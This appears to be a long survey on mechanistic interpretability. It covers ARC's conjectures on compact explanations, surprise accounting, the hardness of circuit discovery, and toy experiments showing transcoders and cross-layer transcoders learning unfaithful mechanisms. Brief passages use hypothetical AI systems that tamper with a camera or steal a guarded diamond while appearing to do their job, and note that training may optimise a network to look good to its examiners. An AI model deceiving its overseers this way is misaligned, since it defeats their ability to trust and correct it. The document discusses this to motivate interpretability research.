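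Hash functions show that a short program may have no short explanation. A hash function scrambles any text into a fixed number of bits, and its code may fill only a page or two. The only known way to explain why the first bit is 1 for one text and 0 for a nearly identical one is to go through the entire calculation for both. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the best available account of such a function is to treat its outputs as random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions also have real structure that no efficient method can find in the finished code. A feature that worked like a hash function would have a compact substitute, its code, but no compact explanation.

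Readable descriptions can be shorter still, because they usually leave things out. "Responds to European surnames" is a useful label for the GPT-2 feature that reacts to "owsky" and "zyk", but it does not give enough information to calculate the feature's activations. A short description is also not necessarily readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not obviously make the contents easier to understand.

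### Christiano's conjecture

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, founder Paul Christiano considers whether explanations are small enough to find. His example is a model that predicts what a camera will show, and often predicts a smiling face. The model may predict the face because a person is standing there, or because someone is going to tamper with the camera. The prediction is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an explanation of the model's steps.

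The simplest hope is that an explanation of a model's behaviour never needs more parameters than the model. If this is true, an explanation of why GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, tends to use "happy" and "smile" together would need at most 175 billion. No person could read an explanation of that size, but a computer could search for it while training the model. If training worked by random guessing, finding the explanation would take no more guesses than finding the model. If training works by small improvements, the argument needs the stronger assumption that a small change to the model never requires a larger change to the explanation.

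Christiano himself gives a counterexample to this hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours, and its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. Yet the explanation for some regularity in the grid may be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. Larger patterns can cause regularities too, while the rules stay the same length, so an explanation can be arbitrarily longer than the rules.

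He responds by limiting the computation needed to find an explanation instead of the explanation's length. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to appear often by chance. Simulating as many random cells as the grid contains should therefore also produce gliders. This suggests the weaker conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

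The weaker conjecture still limits the length of explanations, because a search cannot output more symbols than it takes steps. But training GPT-3 took more than a trillion operations per parameter, so an explanation within this limit could still be vastly longer than the weights. Christiano called the conjecture plausible, but had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample. He also thought that finding an explanation people can understand would be significantly harder than finding any explanation.

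### Coincidences that need a reason

ARC's optimism draws on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a mathematical fact looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform bits in a way that can always be undone.

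The circuits in ARC's conjecture take and return $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a random scramble would turn about one in $2^n$ of these into an output that also ends in $n$ zeros, giving about $2^n$ such cases. For $n=10$ that is 1,024, and the chance of having none is roughly $e^{-1024}$. ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has none, there is some advice that explains why, and a fast checking procedure can recognise that advice. The conjecture also requires the checker to reject all advice for 99% of random circuits, which rules out a checker that accepts everything.

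The advice counts as short if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, so a circuit with 1,000 gates might need a million symbols. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true.

Evidence from mathematics is favourable but incomplete. ARC's researchers went through famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a short informal argument for why each one should be true. The most difficult case was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it.

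Some coincidences are expected by chance and need no explanation. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of one that takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1% chance of occurring. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur by luck. A coincidence needs an explanation only if its chance of occurring is much smaller than one in the number of possibilities considered.

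### Surprise accounting

ARC uses the same idea to score explanations. Surprise accounting adds up two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of an explanation is the amount of coincidence it relies on, or roughly the number of free choices that had to come out right. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two surprises is lower.

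ARC's worked example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
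| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin flip. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so noting the OR adds one bit to the explanation and reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75)\approx 0.415$ bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. Noting this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only slightly more than that from the total surprise. The last pattern shows that the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains in the outputs.

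Surprise accounting therefore doesn't require an explanation to be a proof. Noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise, even though it proves nothing about the circuit. For memorised facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. By the counting argument, this is usually true of functions picked at random.

The totals depend on what one assumes, such as the example's choice that the overall layout of the circuit adds nothing to the total. Researchers have since applied surprise accounting to small trained networks, and a related measure, description length, can serve as a training target for dictionaries.

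### The matching sampling principle

Scoring explanations doesn't guarantee that good ones exist. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes such a guarantee, the matching sampling principle, for questions about a network's average output. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on random inputs. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the outputs, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes 10,000 inputs. ARC believes that an algorithm given a suitable explanation can always do at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure.

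More exactly, let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$. For every architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ with

$$|\pi|\le O(|\theta|)$$

which means that the explanation's length is at most a constant times the number of parameters. For every $\varepsilon$, three conditions must then hold:

- $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
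- Its error is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

The input has two parts, $x$ and $c$. The estimator averages over $x$, and $c$ acts as a question about the network. Without $c$, the explanation could contain the average and the estimator could copy it.

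ARC gives two reasons for limiting the length of explanations. First, a computer has to be able to learn the explanation alongside the network. Second, it would itself be an outrageous coincidence if an object contained much more structure than its own size. The limit still allows an explanation to be as large as the network, so it does not make explanations compact in the sense that interpretability researchers usually want.

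One of ARC's examples shows how the principle applies to functions that have no short description. A circuit takes 100 input bits. A naive estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator then tries all 1,024 combinations, so the explanation doesn't have to describe the unstructured part of the function.

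Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so only the requirement that an estimator be "mechanistic" excludes it. ARC has not formally defined that term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs and return $100/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, unless it had an explanation that covered the rest. ARC considers its judgement of particular cases clear enough to guide research, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle without a definition.

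A second version of the principle also covers finding the explanation. For every training procedure, there should be a procedure that takes about as long and builds the explanation by observing the training from start to finish. This is close to Christiano's conjecture about search cost. It might also avoid the cryptographic problem, since structure that is impossible to find in the finished weights may be visible as it forms during training.

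### Results on random and trained networks

In 2025, ARC found mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling on several problems about random objects. One problem is to estimate how likely a random point on a sphere is to satisfy a list of random linear inequalities. Another is to estimate how often random inputs make a random logical formula true.

The main result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to approximate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates statistics of the activations, called cumulants, one layer at a time. The first cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the activations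 depart from a bell curve. The method uses a polynomial approximation at each nonlinear function and takes the average at the last layer as its estimate.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and for sufficiently small errors $\varepsilon$, the time needed grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling time grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

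The advantage is greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. An event that rare would usually not appear in 5,695 samples.

These networks have independent random weights, so by the counting argument almost none of them has a description much shorter than its weights. The estimator still predicted their average outputs with no explanation beyond the weights, so predicting a network's average behaviour does not require a compact description of the network.

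There is much less evidence on trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. ARC has also partly solved the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. Its explanation consists of large tables of polynomial coefficients, which shows how unreadable such explanations can be. In 2026 ARC conceded that it did not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

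### What an explanation may take for granted

An explanation of a language model, unlike one of a random network, has to take some facts learned from data as given. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the full reason lies in American political history, which the weights do not contain. Inside the model, the link between the names is just a learned fact. However, an explanation that takes too many such facts as given explains nothing. It could treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as another learned fact, even though safety researchers want to explain exactly this kind of behaviour.

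An explanation can also use principles that the model has not learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A description that derives the two facts from gravity might be shorter and predict the model's answers perfectly, but it would attribute to the model a step it never takes. A search for the shortest explanation could also spend unlimited effort rediscovering physics without ever finding the model's own computation.

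Explanations in terms of goals are short for a different reason: they leave out how the goal is achieved. "The shop has food because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves" is a good explanation for most purposes. For an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, the explanation "The camera shows the diamond because the system is competent and wants the camera to show it" is just as short, but it would remain true if the system had stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera.

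ARC's current answer is to treat the data and the network differently. How often people ask a chatbot for homework help is a fact about the world that only observation can establish. ARC accepts sampling for facts of this kind because nobody has optimised the world to look good to the people studying it. Training may have optimised the network in this way, so ARC requires a mechanistic explanation of the network's own computation. This distinction seems reasonable, but ARC has spent very little time on the details.

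### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even if a compact description exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's output after all other neurons are removed. Description length here is the number of neurons in the circuit.

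One problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied is finding a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons, given an MLP, a single input and the number $u$. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and a fast method for one such problem would lead to fast methods for all of them. The problem remains hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit is allowed to be somewhat larger than the smallest one.

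The problem becomes harder still if the circuit must be fully extensionally equivalent to the network, meaning that it matches the network on every possible input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but there is no known shortcut for checking it on all of them. This version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on test data but fail elsewhere.

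They also found an easier problem that is still useful, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential, though it may contain many unnecessary ones. The problem is easier because, if a network's neurons are removed one by one in any order, some single removal must make the output wrong, since the full network gives the right output and the empty one generally does not. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. Popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time if doing so changes little, are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why their circuits are often larger than necessary.

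These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think that experiments so far suggest otherwise. Their results also concern the search for a small set of neurons given only the finished network. Under Christiano's conjecture, the search can follow the network through training, and the explanation need not be a set of neurons, so the conjecture could be true even though finding the smallest circuit is hard.

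### Whether people could understand the result

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are the most hopeful about human understanding. Under the strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to a network's computation but that no explanation could make clear to a person.

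The paper presents the principle as a conjecture and offers no argument for it. It also leaves the class of explanatory complexity undefined, which makes the strong form hard to test. It raises the principle because mechanistic interpretability depends on it. If the weak form is false, explaining networks to people would be largely hopeless.

ARC does not share this hope, and its plans do not depend on it. ARC expects networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully. An explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, but an algorithm could still use it to estimate how often the network will do something dangerous. Such an explanation would do little to help someone who wants to know what a particular feature means.

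In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a compact mechanism exists. They compare networks to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than by following every molecule or neuron. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could, they argue, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

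That last step doesn't always follow, because a short description may be very slow to use. AlphaZero's training program is tiny, but rerunning it before every move would take far too long to play chess. The argument also concerns whole models, and short descriptions of individual features can add up to a very long description of a model. Ten million features described in 100 characters each would fill a gigabyte, far more than anyone could read.

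Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's size serves to handle unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and that a compressed description loses those cases first. Even for a single feature, one sentence may predict its activations well on ordinary text, while any description that also covers the exceptions is nearly as long as the weights.

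## Experiments on tiny networks with a known answer

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model, so researchers can check a description of that mechanism only against further measurements. With a tiny network, they can set the weights by hand and so know the mechanism in advance, or they can list every possible explanation and test them all.

### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues (2025) took the second route. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and looked for the logic gates that each network had learned. Exhaustive search is feasible at this size. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 10 connections, so there are 1,024 possible subsets of connections to keep. With three neurons per hidden layer, there are 18 connections and 262,144 subsets.

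The experiment covered two strategies that interpretability researchers use. In "where-then-what", they first find a sufficient circuit and then work out what each neuron in it computes. In "what-then-where", they start from a proposed algorithm and use the interventions of causal abstraction to search the network's activations for places that match the algorithm's variables.

Méloux and colleagues found more than one valid answer at both stages of each strategy. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different parts of it. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these circuits made no errors, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025)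 notes that the same group also found incompatible circuits in networks with random behaviour.

A network that one can work out by hand shows how a single circuit can have several interpretations. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(2a-b+1),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(2b-a+1)$$

$$y=\frac{\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+\text{ReLU}(h_2-h_1)}{3}$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
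|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To read $h_1$ as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff above which it counts as true. With a cutoff of 2.5, $h_1$ means "$a$ and not $b$". With 1.5 it is a copy of $a$, and with 0.5 it means "$a$ or not $b$". If $h_2$ gets the same cutoff, all three readings account for every output, but they differ in how much of the computation they assign to each layer. In the first reading, the first layer has nearly solved the problem, and the rest of the network only has to combine two results with an OR. In the second, the first layer just copies its inputs, so the later layers do all of the computation.

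The arithmetic is the same in all three cases. The ambiguity appears only when someone translates the arithmetic into logic, which is a coarser description, so the translation needs its own rules.

Méloux and colleagues consider two responses. The pragmatic one is that it may not matter if several explanations work equally well, as long as people want them in order to predict and control a network. The other is that if understanding requires a unique explanation, researchers need stricter criteria than the current ones, perhaps several used together.

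### Looking for a tiebreaker

A stricter criterion is to choose the smallest circuit, but this helps little. *How far can observation take us* repeated part of the experiment on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Many circuits were perfectly accurate on the four possible inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the smallest would not have left just one circuit.

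The next tests used more inputs. Adding random noise to the inputs made all the circuits begin to disagree with the full network, but the two best, numbers 34 and 44, did so to a similar degree. Number 44 seemed to follow the network's numerical output more closely around the input (0,0), while number 34 agreed more often with the network's true-or-false answers. Inputs far outside the normal range, such as (0,10), did not distinguish the two circuits either.

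How the full network was trained also mattered. The first network was trained on noisy inputs, so it learned what to do between the four standard points. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but none was clearly best. Circuit 44 did better than circuit 47 on noisy inputs but worse on distant ones. A few circuits did better than the full network on some noisy inputs, but this doesn't make them better descriptions of it.

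The follow-up, *Poking and editing the circuits*, tests whether changing neurons that a circuit shares with the full network affects both in the same way. Circuit 34 did slightly better on this test than circuit 44. More extreme changes were uninformative, probably because these neurons use tanh, which is nearly flat at extreme values.

The opposite test is to change neurons that the circuit leaves out. If the circuit is a complete explanation, this should make no difference. Changing these neurons within their normal range made very little difference, but extreme values broke both circuits. The omitted neurons can therefore be treated as irrelevant only while their values stay within that range.

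*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. The first is underspecification, where the measurements are too weak to tell the candidates apart. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple ones. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. The remedy in this case is to intervene more specifically.

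Preferring the simplest circuit does not help when a network's answer is overdetermined. Suppose a network computes the same answer in two separate pathways, $p$ and $q$, and outputs the larger of the two results. The circuit containing only $p$ is sufficient, and so is the one containing only $q$. Both are minimal, because neither can lose anything more and remain sufficient. But the $p$ circuit wrongly predicts that deleting $p$ from the full network will change the answer, and the $q$ circuit wrongly predicts the same for $q$. Only a description that includes both pathways predicts all the results. The network has one mechanism with a redundant part, so it was a mistake to look for the smallest circuit.

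### A transcoder that memorises its training data

Circuits at least consist of the network's own neurons. A transcoder has to learn its units from scratch, so it can contain a mechanism that the original never had. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he compares to preliminary results shown at a lab meeting, produced such a case with a layer that takes absolute values:

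$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input entry $x_i$ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. The layer is a ReLU network with two neurons per entry, so we know its mechanism. A transcoder trained on the layer recovered almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then made a single input appear again and again in the transcoder's training data:

$$p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$$

When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder grew a new unit, whose contribution to the output is

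$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

The product $p\cdot x$ is the sum of the first three entries. If $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the unit's activation on $p$ is $3-2=1$, and it outputs $p$. On an input with only one nonzero entry, the sum is at most 1, so the unit is inactive. Olah calls a unit like this, which responds to one input and returns the memorised answer, a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the original network had also memorised $p$, as language models surely do with some texts, but the absolute-value layer treats $p$ like any other input.

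Memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty. The correct solution needs three active units on $p$, one for each nonzero entry, and the memorising unit replaces them with one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, this saves 0.1 active units per input on average. The saving in the training objective is proportional to the frequency of $p$ times the strength of the penalty, which fits Olah's finding that this product controls whether datapoint features form.

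The memorising unit also distorts its neighbours. If the three ordinary units still responded to $p$, the output would be twice as large as it should be, so the transcoder had rotated them until they no longer did. A simplified version of such a unit is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.6\,x_2-0.6\,x_3)$$

It outputs 0 on $p$ and is still correct when $x_1$ is positive and the other two entries are 0. But on the input (0.8, 0.6, 0, …), this unit and its counterpart for $x_2$ output 0.44 and 0.12 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, and the memorising unit outputs 0. A transcoder of this kind could look accurate on average but fail whenever two of these entries are large together.

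### Matching Jacobians

On $p$ itself, the outputs give no sign that anything is wrong. The Jacobian does. It is the table of how much each output changes when each input is nudged. For the first three entries at $p$, with $\lambda=1$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

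In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder, slightly changing $x_1$ moves all three outputs equally because they all come from a unit that responds to the sum of the inputs.

Comparing weights directly would be less useful, because reordering neurons or rescaling their weights changes the weights and leaves the mechanism alone. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is unaffected by both changes. It is a sum over the neurons active on the input:

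$$J(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}})^{\top}$$

Each term in the Jacobian multiplies a neuron's outgoing weights by its incoming ones. Reordering the terms does not change the Jacobian, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing ones. Which terms appear depends on the input, so the Jacobians over a whole dataset show which neurons are active together.

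Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that the penalty adds up the squares of all the entries of $J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}$. Calculating every entry would take far too much computation for a large layer, but the penalty can be estimated using random vectors. If $v$ is a random vector, the average of $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$ is proportional to the full penalty, and each $Jv$ takes little computation. With this penalty, the memorising unit disappeared, but the ordinary units for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

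A transcoder can also improve its match to the original Jacobian with units that do none of the actual computation. Olah observed such units, which have large weights and very negative offsets, so they are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, at $x_1=1$ the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.999)$ has an activation of only 0.001, so it adds very little to a penalty on the sum of activations, but it adds 1 to the Jacobian. Olah reduced the problem with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations and so comes closer to counting active units. He also suggests penalising each unit's contribution to the Jacobian, but did not test this.

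For real language models, an exact match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it switches on all ten. Olah expects the Jacobian to then have one strong component, for the active feature, and about nine weak ones, for other features that share its neurons. The weak components are a side effect of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them exactly would need extra units to describe the interference. Training should therefore bring the Jacobians closer together without making them identical, but Olah does not say how close they should get. Later researchers have compared Jacobians in real language models.

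### A wrong mechanism or a complicated one

Olah uses the experiment to divide complaints about dictionaries into two kinds. Some are about mechanistic faithfulness, meaning whether the transcoder captures the mechanism the network uses. The memorising unit fails to capture it. Others are about simplicity, meaning whether the transcoder describes a true mechanism as simply as possible. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as positions on a circle, while a dictionary covers the circle with seven separate features. That description would be accurate but longer and harder to follow than necessary.

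Olah thinks needless complication makes understanding harder, while an unfaithful mechanism defeats the purpose of looking inside the network, because the explanation may be false in the unfamiliar cases where someone relies on it. He accepts that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree and that many complaints involve both problems. The absolute-value experiment also shows that simplicity and faithfulness can conflict. The false description of $p$ was simpler than the true one by the measure used in training, the number of active units.

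### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A transcoder that replaces one layer at a time can go wrong only so far, because it must reproduce the network's state after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step, in which case they are probably the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because it can compute a layer's output from features several layers earlier.

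*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests what follows from this freedom. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d)$$

with inputs of +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

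If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The pair $g$ and $h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to confuse matters.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Its reconstruction was perfect, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation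 with a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders, trained on the same network one layer at a time, kept the second step, and their second-layer features read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

Intervening on $e$ shows the difference between the network and the CLT. When $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$ and $d=-1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, and $i$ is $1+1-1=1$. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 before the second layer, the network's answer changes to 0. The CLT's answer remains 1 because it comes directly from features that read the original inputs.

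The researchers attribute this to the training objective. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little or no penalty. Some CLTs keep a fixed number of active features, so the extra writing adds none. Others have a penalty that depends on the length of a feature's output weights, usually with the weights for all layers treated as one long vector. Four sets of weights of length 1 then have a combined length of $\sqrt{4}=2$, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. The objective therefore favors one feature that writes to every layer over a chain of features that each write once.

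This argument fits the inputs for which the answer is true, where the CLT has one active feature and a faithful copy of the network's neurons would have three. But over all 16 inputs, the faithful copy averages only 1.25 active units, while the CLT that the researchers analysed in detail averaged about two. The toy network therefore shows that training can arrive at the shortcut even when a sparser solution is available.

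The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows the correct circuits. The researchers trained a CLT and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small under matching conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they traced which features contributed to the model's most likely next token. With ordinary transcoders, the contributions built up steadily over the layers, while with a CLT, nearly all of them came from the first two layers.

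The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT License, a standard software licence containing the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Ordinary transcoders showed one group of features promoting any form of "sell" and another promoting present-tense verbs, which together produce "sell". This suggests that Gemma uses general knowledge of grammar, with some memorised corrections. The CLT had no counterpart to the present-tense features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

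The present-tense features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new texts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 comparison texts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence that the researchers made up. These results make it unlikely that the features are specific to a memorised text. They do not establish how Gemma recites the licence, because parasite features can also steer a model. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case and the ordinary transcoders wrong.

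Merging features across layers is sometimes correct, since CLTs are meant to remove repeated copies of a feature. To tell a repeated feature from a skipped step, the researchers propose blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

### Does the skipped step matter?

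Commenters questioned how much the result matters. One, who cared only about wrong predictions, asked for a test with inputs other than +1 and −1, where the CLT and the network might give different outputs. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that this could be a useful test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, so a one-layer CLT might be acceptable. Lange replied that it could not be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task. The same reader suggested that in the licence example the CLT might simply have missed one feature. Lange answered that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so the omission is not an isolated accident.

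The toy network supports Lange on the first point, even by the reader's own standard. The CLT wrongly predicts what happens when someone changes $e$, and predicting the effects of such changes is one of the main uses of a circuit.

The researchers' preferred fix, which they had not tried, is to penalise a feature's output weights separately for each layer, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. A third commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3, a family of models from Alibaba, and saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts and greatly reduce the compute needed to train CLTs.

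### A language model with known units

The networks so far process a handful of numbers. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose MLP units are also known. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a built-in rule keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero:

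$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

The output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A sparse dictionary is supposed to find this kind of decomposition.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Their automated interpretability score was 86.6%. An ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well scored 60.5%, and guessing would score 50%. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises.

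Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself, so both could in principle have recovered its vectors exactly. For each true output vector, they found the most similar vector in the dictionary and measured the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The most similar of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24.

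| Active features | SAE: error | SAE: similarity | Transcoder: error | Transcoder: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.720 |

The transcoder recovered the true vectors much better than the SAE in every setting, including two with other sparsity rules. Korznikov and colleagues think it did better because it has the harder task of producing the layer's output without seeing it. Many sets of directions can rebuild a layer's outputs, but fewer also make it possible to predict from the input which directions should be active.

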